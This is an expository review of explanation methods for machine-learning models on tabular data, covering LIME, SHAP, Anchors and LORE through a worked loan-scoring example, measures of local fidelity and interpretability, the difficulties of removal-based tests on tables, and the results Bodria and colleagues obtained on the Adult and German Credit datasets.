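# Benchmarking explanation methods on tabular data: local fidelity and human interpretability

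## How single predictions from tables are explained, and two ways to judge the explanation

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns. Each row is a case, such as a loan applicant or a patient, and each column is a named feature, which may be numerical (income, age) or categorical (occupation, marital status). Banks, hospitals and courts keep much of their data about people in tables, and machine-learning models trained on those tables produce credit scores, fraud alerts and estimates of medical risk. Many of these models are too complicated for people to understand. A typical one adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees. An engineer could print every branch, but nobody could work out from the printout why one applicant scored 0.75 and another 0.40. Such models are called black boxes, a term that *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi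 and colleagues, 2018) uses for any predictor whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but not interpretable by humans.

An accurate black-box model can still be wrong in ways that matter. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe a model of death from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, probably because doctors had treated them sooner and more of them had survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthmatics low priority. Explanations of a few predictions would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor would have recognized the problem. The law may also require explanations. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, note that many people read a right to an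 explanation into the clauses on automated decisions in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, though lawyers disagree about them.

A local explanation covers one prediction, which is what a refused applicant wants, while a global explanation describes the whole model. An explainer is a method that produces local explanations. For tables, these mostly come in two forms. A feature attribution gives each feature a signed number for its contribution to the prediction. A rule explanation is an if-then condition under which the model always or nearly always gives the same prediction.

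### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

f = 0.10 + 0.40·income + 0.20·income·savings + 0.05·tenure

The applicant has a good income, some savings and a long tenure in the same job, so each feature equals 1. Each feature's baseline value, which an explainer substitutes when it "removes" the feature, is 0. The applicant scores 0.75 and someone at baseline on every feature scores 0.10, so an explanation has to account for a difference of 0.65. The product of income and savings complicates this, because savings add 0.20 for a person with an income and nothing for a person without one.

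A real explainer would not have the formula and could only submit applicants and read off their scores. Three yes-or-no features make eight possible applicants, who score 0.10 with none of the features, 0.50 with income alone, 0.10 with savings alone, 0.15 with tenure alone, 0.70 with income and savings, 0.55 with income and tenure, 0.15 with savings and tenure, and 0.75 with all three.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near the case

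Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on the bet that a model too tangled to summarise as a whole may be close to a straight line in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME first perturbs the case, making thousands of altered copies. It then queries the black box for a score on each copy, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Last, it fits a simple model to the scores, usually a linear one, so that errors on nearby copies cost more than errors on distant ones. This simple model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

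Σ_z π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here x is the case, z runs over the copies and f is the black box. The weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of the surrogate g, measured, for example, by the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model or the depth of a tree. The surrogate takes as input a simplified version of each copy, in which every entry is 1 or 0.

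Text has an obvious simplification, in which each word is either present or absent. For a table, somebody has to decide what it means for an income to be "absent", and that decision affects the result. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the default code for numerical features, which cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a copy, the code picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve. The simplified entry for a feature is 1 if the copy's value is in the same bin as the original's and 0 otherwise. Each feature in a different bin multiplies the copy's weight by the same factor. The code makes 5,000 copies by default.

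With ten features, the chance that one of LIME's copies shares all ten bins with the original is one in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million, so a sample of 5,000 will usually contain no such copy. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) says that binning before sampling generally makes the neighbourhood more global than local, and that the distance weights counterbalance this. The weights can do so only partly, because they can't add nearby copies that LIME never drew. The code also draws each feature independently, so the copies lose any correlation between income and savings in the training data.

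Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients meet two minimum requirements. If the black box is linear, they are proportional to its true coefficients, and a feature that the black box ignores gets zero, up to sampling noise. But they also showed that the explanation depends only on which bins the case falls into, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of a bin edge can get completely different explanations. For some kernel widths, a coefficient can cancel to zero. LIME also produces artefacts that may mislead on models that partition the table into boxes, as decision trees do. This last result is the most concerning because tree ensembles are a standard choice for tabular data.

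In the loan model, the surrogate's coefficients depend on how the copies are weighted. If the copies are the eight possible applicants, there is no penalty, and each feature at baseline multiplies a copy's weight by w, least squares gives income a coefficient of 0.40 + 0.20p, savings 0.20p and tenure 0.05, where p = 1/(1 + w). With equal weights (w = 1), the coefficients are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05. If each change halves the weight (w = 0.5), they are about 0.53, 0.13 and 0.05. As w approaches zero, they approach 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05. The income and savings coefficients change even though the model and the applicant stay the same. This happens because a linear surrogate cannot reproduce the product of income and savings, and the weights determine how much of the product's effect is added to their coefficients. With equal weights, the surrogate misses the true score by 0.05 on every one of the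 eight applicants, including the one it is supposed to explain.

### SHAP: averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. To use it on a prediction, treat the features as the players. Write v(S) for the score when the features in the set S keep the applicant's values and the explainer removes the rest. With d features in all, the share of feature i is

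φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φ_i is the average amount that the feature adds, over all orders of adding features.

The loan model's three features can be added in six orders. In the three where income comes before savings, income adds 0.40 and savings add 0.20. In the other three, savings add nothing and income adds 0.60. The averages are 0.50 for income and 0.10 for savings. Tenure adds 0.05 in every order. The three shares sum to 0.65, the whole gap between the applicant and the baseline.

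Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula. They considered explanations that add up one number per feature and required three properties. The numbers must sum to the prediction (local accuracy), a missing feature must get zero (missingness), and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall (consistency). Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. The theorem determines how to divide the credit once v is fixed, but it doesn't define what "removing" a feature means, which remains a problem.

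Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, the average score over cases that share the applicant's values on the features in S. The starting point is therefore the average prediction, and the Shapley values explain the difference between the applicant's prediction and that average (*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, 2019). The loan model's single baseline of zeros is a simpler substitute for this average.

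Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, approximates these values in two separate ways. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets, which is eight for the loan model and over a billion for thirty features, so Kernel SHAP uses a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee derived the one weighting that makes the regression return Shapley values:

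π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match the baseline and the applicant's own score exactly. The regression has no complexity penalty. This part of the error is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more samples.

The other approximation does not go away with more samples. Conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so Kernel SHAP assumes that the features are independent and replaces the removed ones with values from other rows, regardless of the applicant's remaining features. If savings and income are correlated, it will query the model on people with large savings and no income, even though the training data may contain almost no such people. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that averaging over the conditional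 distribution is the only way to remove features that is consistent with both the laws of probability and the data.

### Two attributions for one applicant

A simpler way to produce an attribution is to set one of the applicant's features to its baseline value, leave the others alone and record how far the score falls. The score drops from 0.75 to 0.15 for income, to 0.55 for savings and to 0.70 for tenure.

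| Feature | Shapley value | Fall in score when removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Savings | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Tenure | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The right-hand column describes how the model responds to a single change. If the applicant asks "what if I had no savings?", the correct answer is 0.20, not the Shapley figure of 0.10. But the column doesn't work as a division of credit, because it counts the joint effect of income and savings twice, once under each name, and so adds up to 0.85 when there is only 0.65 to explain. The Shapley column splits that joint effect of 0.20 equally between the two and adds up to exactly 0.65, but its figures for income and savings don't match any single change the applicant could make.

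Covert and colleagues favour the Shapley value as the most complete summary, while granting that the drawbacks of the alternatives depend on the use. Their strongest argument against removing features one at a time is that it can miss features that overlap. If the loan model is changed so that either income or savings is enough to earn the full 0.65, removing only one of them changes nothing. Both therefore get zero, although together they account for everything. The Shapley value gives each 0.325. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had already met this problem when they tested explainers on models whose important features they knew. A procedure that removed features one by one did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because changing a single feature often left a tree's output unchanged.

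So the two columns measure different things, and LIME can produce either. Covert and colleagues show that LIME's regression, without its penalty, returns the one-at-a-time figures if it gives weight only to copies with at most one feature missing, and the Shapley values if it uses Kernel SHAP's weighting. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already reported that this weighting and LIME's usual exponential one credit non-linear effects to features quite differently. This complicates comparisons between explainers, because the right-hand column will by construction score better on a test that removes one feature at a time and measures the drop, while the Shapley column will score better on a test that checks whether the numbers add up.

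### Anchors and LORE: rules instead of weights

Suppose the bank approves every applicant who scores 0.60 or more. Our applicant scores 0.75 and is approved. The score would fall below the threshold without income (0.15) or without savings (0.55), but not without tenure (0.70). Income and savings therefore matter equally to the decision, even though the Shapley value for income is five times that for savings. The rule "if income and savings, then approve" captures this directly.

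Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed a way to find such rules for any model. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets and that almost guarantees the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. The explainer draws perturbed cases that satisfy the conditions and measures the rule's precision, which is the share of them with the same prediction as the original. Precision must reach a threshold, which they set at 0.95. A rule's coverage is the share of all perturbed cases to which it applies, and the method favors wide coverage among rules that are precise enough. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, concentrating its queries on the most promising candidates, until the precision very probably meets the threshold. On data from the lending site Lending Club, with a model of 400 boosted trees, one anchor for a bad loan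 was "FICO score ≤ 649" (FICO is an American credit score). For scores in the middle range, the anchors also needed a condition on the size of the loan. Borderline cases may need longer rules, which are less convenient, and applicants are most likely to complain in these cases.

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues object that LIME scatters its copies at random, regardless of where the decision changes. Their method, LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), generates similar cases with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidates and keeps the fittest. Half of the cases get the same decision as the original and half get the opposite one. LORE trains a small decision tree on them and takes its rule from the branch that contains the original case. It also gives counterfactual rules, the smallest changes that lead to a branch with the other outcome. In their example, a 22-year-old with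 no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule is that applicants aged 25 or under with no job are refused more than 5,000. Two counterfactuals would reverse the decision: being over 25 and asking for at most 5,000, or having a job as a clerk and a car.

For a refused applicant, this is more useful than a list of weights. But Guidotti and colleagues define the counterfactual by the small tree's prediction, so whether the bank's actual model would also change its prediction depends on how well the tree imitates that model near this applicant.

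### Local fidelity and human interpretability

The first of two criteria for judging an explanation is local fidelity, which is how well the explanation matches the model's behaviour at and near the case explained. The term comes from the LIME paper, where Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature may matter a great deal across the whole model but very little for one person, or the reverse. Researchers mainly measure local fidelity in two ways. Surrogate fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the original model's, and faithfulness is whether the prediction changes when someone removes or alters the features ranked as important.

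Human interpretability is how well people can read and use the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable when it can explain its behavior in terms a person understands, so interpretability depends on the reader. The LIME paper suggests that a machine-learning engineer may be able to understand a small probabilistic network, while a lay person would prefer a short list of weighted features, and that nobody can take in a list of thousands. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, also separate fidelity from interpretability, but study only fidelity because interpretability is so hard to define.

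An explanation can be interpretable without being locally faithful, and the reverse. Suppose a second applicant has savings but no income, and is told "your savings added 0.10 to your score". The sentence is easy to understand but false, because savings add nothing without an income. The figure comes from a straight line fitted to all eight applicants with equal weights, which summarizes the model on average but is wrong about this person. For a model with thirty yes-or-no features, a table of its score for every combination would be exact, but it would have over a billion rows, far too many for an applicant to read.

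The more troublesome explanations are correct and easy to read but still leave people with a false belief. Savings are worth 0.20 to the first applicant, but a loan officer who assumes the same for the second will get the prediction wrong. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues' main criticism of linear explanations, including their own LIME, is that the weights don't show which other cases they apply to. In their example, which uses a model of film reviews, "not" has a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", which would mislead anyone who applied it to "not good". A rule includes the conditions under which it applies, so a reader can check whether they hold.

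LIME's objective treats the two criteria as a trade-off, using the sum of squared errors to measure fidelity and the penalty Ω to account for the reader's limits. Dasgupta and colleagues likewise expect simpler explanations to be less faithful in general. But Ω counts coefficients, and finding out whether a person does better with six than with twelve requires data on people, which the formula doesn't include.

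### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing explanations by how much of the real situation they keep.

The cheapest level of evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, called functionally grounded, involves no people. A program computes a score from a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses or how shallow a tree is. Measures of local fidelity belong at this level because they need only the model and the explanation. Human interpretability can be scored this way only indirectly, through a proxy such as complexity, meaning how widely an attribution spreads over the features. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

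In human-grounded evaluation, people perform a simplified task. They can be laypeople, which keeps costs down and allows large samples. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see a case and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The LIME paper includes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted the model before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards.

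The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users perform the real task or a close part of it. Doctors diagnose patients, or credit officers decide on loans, with and without the explanations, and the experimenter counts errors found or better decisions made. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such trials to include explanations written by people as a baseline, because the useful comparison is with what a competent colleague would have said. They concede that this kind of evaluation is hard to do well. It takes experts' time, and each trial tests only one task.

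## Why explanation benchmarks for tables came later than those for images and text

A benchmark for explainers fixes the data, the models and the scoring rules, so that researchers can compare explainers on equal terms. In 2018, images and text had a benchmark with answers marked by people. Large benchmarks for tables began to appear in 2022, even though the data behind the loan decisions and diagnoses that people most want explained is mostly in tables.

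The most thorough search for earlier work on tables is a 2024 review by Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*. They searched six databases for papers published up to February 2023 and got 11,884 results, of which 5,928 remained after they removed duplicates and papers without peer review. They screened titles and abstracts to reduce these to 151, then read those in full and kept 65 that tested local explainers on tables without human participants, or described in detail how to do so.

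The reviewers conclude that researchers rarely evaluate explainers on tabular data. Their count alone can't prove this, because they did not run the same search for images and text. The inconsistency among the 65 papers is better evidence. Velmurugan and colleagues found 20 criteria in them, seven of which appear in only one paper each. Surrogate fidelity went by ten names, including "adherence", "purity" and "hit", so a reader could miss that two papers measured the same thing.

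### People can outline a cat but not a default

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked ten people to outline the area that mattered most for recognizing the object in each of 100 ImageNet photographs. They overlaid the ten outlines to make a weighted mask for each photograph. For text, two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted the words that identified the topic in newsgroup posts on electronics and medicine, with 100 posts on each topic. Mohseni and Ragan compared the image masks, pixel by pixel, with LIME's explanations of an image classifier. Precision was 0.39, so roughly three fifths of what LIME highlighted lay outside the area people had marked. Recall was 0.58, so LIME highlighted a little over half of that area.

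Mohseni and Ragan mention tables as possible material, but their benchmark contains none, and it is hard to see how they could have added any. Anyone can outline a cat in a photograph, but ten people shown a row with a loan applicant's age, income and savings could only guess which columns show that she will default, because the default isn't visible in the row as the cat is in the photograph.

Experts can do better than guess which features matter, and the 2024 review cites three papers that used their annotations. But experts mark what should matter in the world, which may differ from what the model uses. A correct explanation of the pneumonia model described earlier would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, so it would contradict a doctor's annotation and score worse. Velmurugan and colleagues observe that such a disagreement can mean that either the model or the explanation is wrong,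 and the comparison can't show which. Images have the same problem. An accurate heatmap for the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would highlight the snow and score badly against outlines of the animals. The test that tables lacked was therefore mostly of whether explanations look reasonable to people, and only indirectly of local fidelity.

Explanations for tabular data are also harder to check by eye. Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, point out that early explainers dealt mainly with image classifiers, where anyone can read a map of influential pixels at once, and that columns have no natural equivalent. A viewer can see that something is wrong when a heatmap highlights the snow, but "Savings: 0.10" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Long rows add to the difficulty. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in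 *Overlooked and Underutilized*, note that people take in a picture of a million pixels as one object but have to read a row of 500 columns value by value.

Checking explanations by eye was common. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviews 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining models, and a third of them offered only anecdotal evidence that the method worked.

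### Measures made for pixels and neural networks

Three quarters of those 312 papers explain neural networks. That shaped the tests, because a neural network has a useful gradient and a set of weights that a tester can scramble, and a tree ensemble has neither. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input moves slightly. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and explainers and measures that need gradients don't work on it. If scrambling a network's weights doesn't change an explanation, the explanation can't have described what the network had learned.

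Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, assessed which families of measures suit tables. They kept faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity. They dropped localization, which needs a spatial region; randomization, which is more useful for deep networks; and tests of formal axioms, many of which apply only to particular kinds of explainer. By their count, 11 of the 27 measures in Quantus, the broadest software library for scoring explanations, belong to the families they dropped.

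| Measure | How it works on images | On tables |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Compare the heatmap with a marked region | Does not carry over: columns have no spatial arrangement |
| Weight randomization | Scramble the network's weights and see whether the explanation changes | Neural networks only; for other models, testers can shuffle the training labels and retrain |
| Pixel flipping | Replace pixels in order of importance and track the prediction | Carries over with columns as pixels, but needs a baseline value |
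| Sensitivity | Add slight noise and compare the explanations | Carries over for numerical columns |
| Complexity | Compute how widely the attribution spreads | Carries over unchanged |

Even when a measure works for tables, the software that implements it may not accept them. Quantus accepts only images for pixel flipping, so Pereira and colleagues reshaped every row into a four-dimensional array and treated the columns as pixels.

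The type of data seems to limit where sensitivity can be used, although Velmurugan and colleagues see no restriction. An income can rise by one per cent, but a category such as marital status has no equivalent small change. Many models also need categories in numerical form, usually through one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. Adding slight noise can then give a person a value of 1.03 for married and 0.02 for divorced, which matches no real marital status. *Explainability Fact Sheets* adds that one-hot encoding can make a model incompatible with some explainers.

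### Removing a column makes people who could not exist

Faithfulness tests cause the most trouble with tables because they depend on removing features. As Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues describe in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a tester can blur a pixel or delete a word, but a column must always hold some value.

No value in a table is obviously neutral. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) contrast a black pixel, which may well stand for missing information, with a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 is simply one of the categories. Blurring doesn't help, because it mixes each pixel with its neighbors and the order of columns is arbitrary. To use it, Haug and colleagues had to shuffle the columns 1,000 times and average the results. The column mean, another common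 choice, can be highly atypical, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns. If half the applicants own a home (1) and half don't (0), the mean is 0.5, which matches no applicant. Images have the same problem to a lesser degree, since black and gray can also carry information in a photograph, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out.

Substituted values also have to fit the rest of the row. If marital status takes up four one-hot columns and a program switches them on and off independently, only 4 of the 16 combinations describe a possible person. Conflicts between ordinary columns are harder to spot. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Karolczak and Stefanowski give the example of a ten-year-old with a PhD, and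 a small calculation shows how much damage such a row can do.

Suppose a model predicts the chance of a high income from age and education, and nobody under 16 in the training data has a doctorate. One decision tree splits on the doctorate first and predicts 0.80 for anyone who has one, 0.02 for children without one, and 0.30 for adults without one. A second tree splits on age first and predicts 0.02 for every child, 0.80 for adults with a doctorate, and 0.30 for adults without one. Both trees give the same prediction for every person in the data. A tester checks an explanation of the prediction for a 45-year-old woman with a doctorate by replacing one feature at a time with a value from another row.

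| Input | Doctorate-first tree | Age-first tree |
|---|---|---|
| Age 45, doctorate (the real case) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Age 45, no doctorate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Age 10, doctorate | 0.80 | 0.02 |

Replacing her age does not change the score on the doctorate-first tree, so age appears irrelevant there. On the age-first tree, replacing her age lowers the score by 0.78, while replacing her doctorate lowers it by 0.50, so age appears to be the most important feature. An explainer that ranked the doctorate first would therefore pass on the first tree and fail on the second, only because the trees give different scores to a child with a doctorate, who does not exist.

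The trees are different functions, and the test describes each of them correctly, which an engineer worried about corrupted records might want to know. But the result doesn't show how either tree treats the woman or anyone resembling her. One criterion in the 2024 review is that two models trained on the same data and making similar predictions should get similar explanations. A removal test that works this way will penalize an explainer for meeting that criterion.

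Correlated columns, which most tables have, produce a milder version of the same fault. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) plots two correlated features whose training data lie along a diagonal. Shuffling one feature's values between rows spreads the points across the whole square. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, must then extrapolate to regions with almost no training data, and the correlated features appear too important. The experiment measured importance across the whole model, but Kernel SHAP and most removal tests make the same kind of swap for a single case.

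The distortion can also come from the reference data. Barr and colleagues generated tables from formulas they had chosen, so they knew which features mattered, and found that SHAP values shrank when two informative features were correlated. When they gave the explainer uncorrelated reference rows without changing the model, the values returned almost to their earlier level. Neighbouring pixels are also correlated, but LIME can group them into patches and remove each patch whole. In a table, a column's position doesn't show which other columns it belongs with.

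In one of the repairs that Borgonovo and colleagues propose, the program first converts each column to a bell-curve scale. A regression then predicts the feature from the other columns, and the program shuffles only the part that the regression could not predict. The conversion keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. If the dependence between columns has a particular form (a Gaussian copula), the altered rows provably follow the same distribution as the real ones. The method requires an extra regression for every feature. It also relies on ranking values from low to high, which makes little sense for occupation or marital status.

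Tree ensembles can make a removal test uninformative in another way. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports removal scores for XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble. SHAP scored 0.620 after the top three features were removed and 0.620 after 82 were removed, while LIME scored 0.622 and 0.620. On a neural network, removing three features gave 0.839 for SHAP and 0.984 for LIME. A benchmark run only on the XGBoost model could hardly have distinguished the two explainers.

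In their guidelines, Velmurugan and colleagues set out the purposes, data, models and explainers that suit each criterion the literature covers well enough. They find three ways to check whether an explanation names the features that the model really uses. The first is to compare the explanation with a transparent model, but a bank with a transparent model wouldn't need an explainer. The second is to compare it with a full Shapley calculation, which is slow, and anyone who accepts that calculation as definitive could just use it. The third is to perturb the features, which is the most practical method on a real model, but they warn that its results change with the size and type of the perturbation.

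### Tables were common in demonstrations

The claim that tables were neglected is somewhat overstated. Adult, a set of American census records used to predict who earns over $50,000, and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants, have been used for years to demonstrate explanation methods. Haug and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the explainability literature often used tabular datasets as benchmarks. Images, text and tables were the three most used kinds of data in the 312 papers, although the conferences surveyed included some that specialise in computer vision and language. Bodria and colleagues likewise treat tables as one of three principal data types. Tables are even the most used of the three in medicine, where *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts 35 studies that used them, against 27 for images and 4 for text.

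Researchers used tables to show that an explainer ran and gave sensible-looking output, but they had few shared tests to show which explainer was right. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark that started with tables, gives as one of its reasons that nobody clearly knew which explainers did well even on simple tables. Other benchmarks followed, including BEExAI, which scored explainers on about fifty tables. Pereira and colleagues later wrote, in May 2026, that to their knowledge nobody had run a complete benchmark of faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity on a large number of tables, which is true only on a narrow reading given BEExAI's earlier work.

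Tests with people have been scarce for explanation methods on all types of data, not only tables. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share of papers with such evidence at 0.7% across data types. This is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and would miss experiments mentioned later in the paper. Of the 312 papers, 22% had a user study, but all 312 came from twelve leading conferences. In August 2026, *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still described human evaluation as underused and automatic tests as dominant.

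As of late 2026, tables have automatic benchmarks too. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) scores explainers on images, time series and tables. The explainers struggled to match the known answers even on simple black-and-white images, so explaining images is not a solved problem either. Karolczak and Stefanowski report that nobody has yet made explanations built from typical parts of examples, which are common for images, work on tables. The harder problem is that removal tests on tables can invent impossible rows, such as a ten-year-old with a doctorate, which make the scores less reliable. Adding more datasets does not fix this.

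## Bodria and colleagues: four explainers on credit and income data

In 2021, before the large benchmarks for tabular data appeared, Bodria and colleagues applied the same numerical tests to LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LORE on the Adult and German Credit datasets. The tests take up about two pages of their survey of explanation methods. The journal version, published in 2023, reports the same scores but summarizes them more favorably.

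They trained three black-box models on each table: a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and two tree ensembles, XGBoost and CatBoost. For every combination of table, model and explainer, they averaged the scores over 50 test records. They scored all four explainers on surrogate fidelity but only LIME and SHAP on faithfulness, because that test needs a number for each feature and the other two explainers produce rules, which don't have one.

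### Surrogate fidelity: how often the decisions match

Bodria and colleagues compare the surrogate's predictions with the black box's on the cases that trained the surrogate. Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (2022), a follow-up by four of the same six researchers, specify that the score is an accuracy. If n cases z trained the surrogate g, then

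fidelity = (number of cases z on which g and f give the same decision) / n

In the loan example, the bank approves applicants who score at least 0.60. Two of the eight possible applicants qualify, the one with all three features and the one with only income and savings. With equal weights, LIME's surrogate is 0.05 + 0.50·income + 0.10·savings + 0.05·tenure. Its one mistake is to score the applicant with only income and tenure at 0.60 instead of 0.55, which approves someone the bank refuses. Its fidelity is therefore 7/8, or 0.875.

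A surrogate that refused everybody would score 0.75, yet it would be wrong about the applicant whose decision it was supposed to explain. Bodria and colleagues don't report what a constant guess would score on their data, so a fidelity of 0.98 is hard to judge. LORE's 0.98 is probably stronger evidence of a good surrogate than LIME's, because LORE builds its neighbourhood with half the cases on each side of the decision, so a constant guess would score only 0.50 there.

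### Faithfulness: a correlation with the effect of removal

Write φ_i for the attribution of feature i, and Δ_i for the fall in the score when feature i alone goes to its baseline value. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two lists:

r = Σ (φ_i − φ̄)(Δ_i − Δ̄) / √[ Σ (φ_i − φ̄)² · Σ (Δ_i − Δ̄)² ]

The bars mark averages over the features. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

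For the first loan applicant, the Shapley values are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05, and the falls are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05. The formula gives 0.138 / (0.349 × 0.402), or about 0.99. An explainer that removes one feature at a time scores exactly 1, because its attributions are the falls themselves.

When one feature dominates, the correlation can be high even if the explainer's figures are wrong. If an explainer swapped the figures for savings and tenure, the correlation would still be 0.93. If it multiplied every figure by ten, the correlation would stay at 0.99, but the figures would account for a difference of 6.5 when the actual difference in the score is 0.65.

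Bodria and colleagues write that the method removes features "incrementally", which could mean that each feature stays out when the next one is removed. If so, removing income, then savings, then tenure in the loan model lowers the score by 0.60, 0 and 0.05. Measured against these drops, the Shapley values score 0.98 and the one-at-a-time figures 0.94, which reverses their ranking. The description of the test also omits the baseline value, which matters a good deal for tabular data.

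### The ranking reverses

| Table | Black box | LIME: fidelity | LIME: faithfulness | SHAP: fidelity | SHAP: faithfulness | Anchors: fidelity | LORE: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.979 | 0.099 (0.30) | 0.613 | 0.38 (0.37) | 0.989 | 0.984 |
| Adult | XGBoost | 0.977 | 0.030 (0.32) | 0.877 | 0.36 (0.49) | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| Adult | CatBoost | 0.96 | 0.077 (0.32) | 0.777 | 0.44 (0.37) | 0.988 | 0.989 |
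| German Credit | Logistic regression | 0.984 | 0.23 (0.60) | 0.910 | 0.19 (0.63) | 0.730 | 0.983 |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.16 (0.26) | 0.821 | 0.44 (0.21) | 0.802 | 0.982 |
| German Credit | CatBoost | 0.979 | 0.34 (0.33) | 0.670 | 0.43 (0.32) | 0.620 | 0.981 |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations over the 50 records. The preprint calls the fidelity scores "relatively high". The journal version puts them above 90% for all the methods, which is wrong for SHAP in five of the six rows and for Anchors in three.

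LIME scores higher than SHAP on fidelity in every row of the table but lower on faithfulness in five, so the choice between them can depend on the measure used. On Adult with XGBoost, LIME scores 0.977 for fidelity and 0.03 for faithfulness, while SHAP scores 0.877 and 0.36.

The faithfulness scores vary widely from record to record, but the gap on Adult with XGBoost is probably not due to chance. With 50 records, the standard errors of the two averages are about 0.05 and 0.07, so the difference of 0.33 is roughly four times their combined error. The order is much less certain for a single record. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, LIME would still score higher on nearly three records in ten. On German Credit, the differences for logistic regression (0.04, in LIME's favour) and CatBoost (0.09, in SHAP's) are small enough to be noise.

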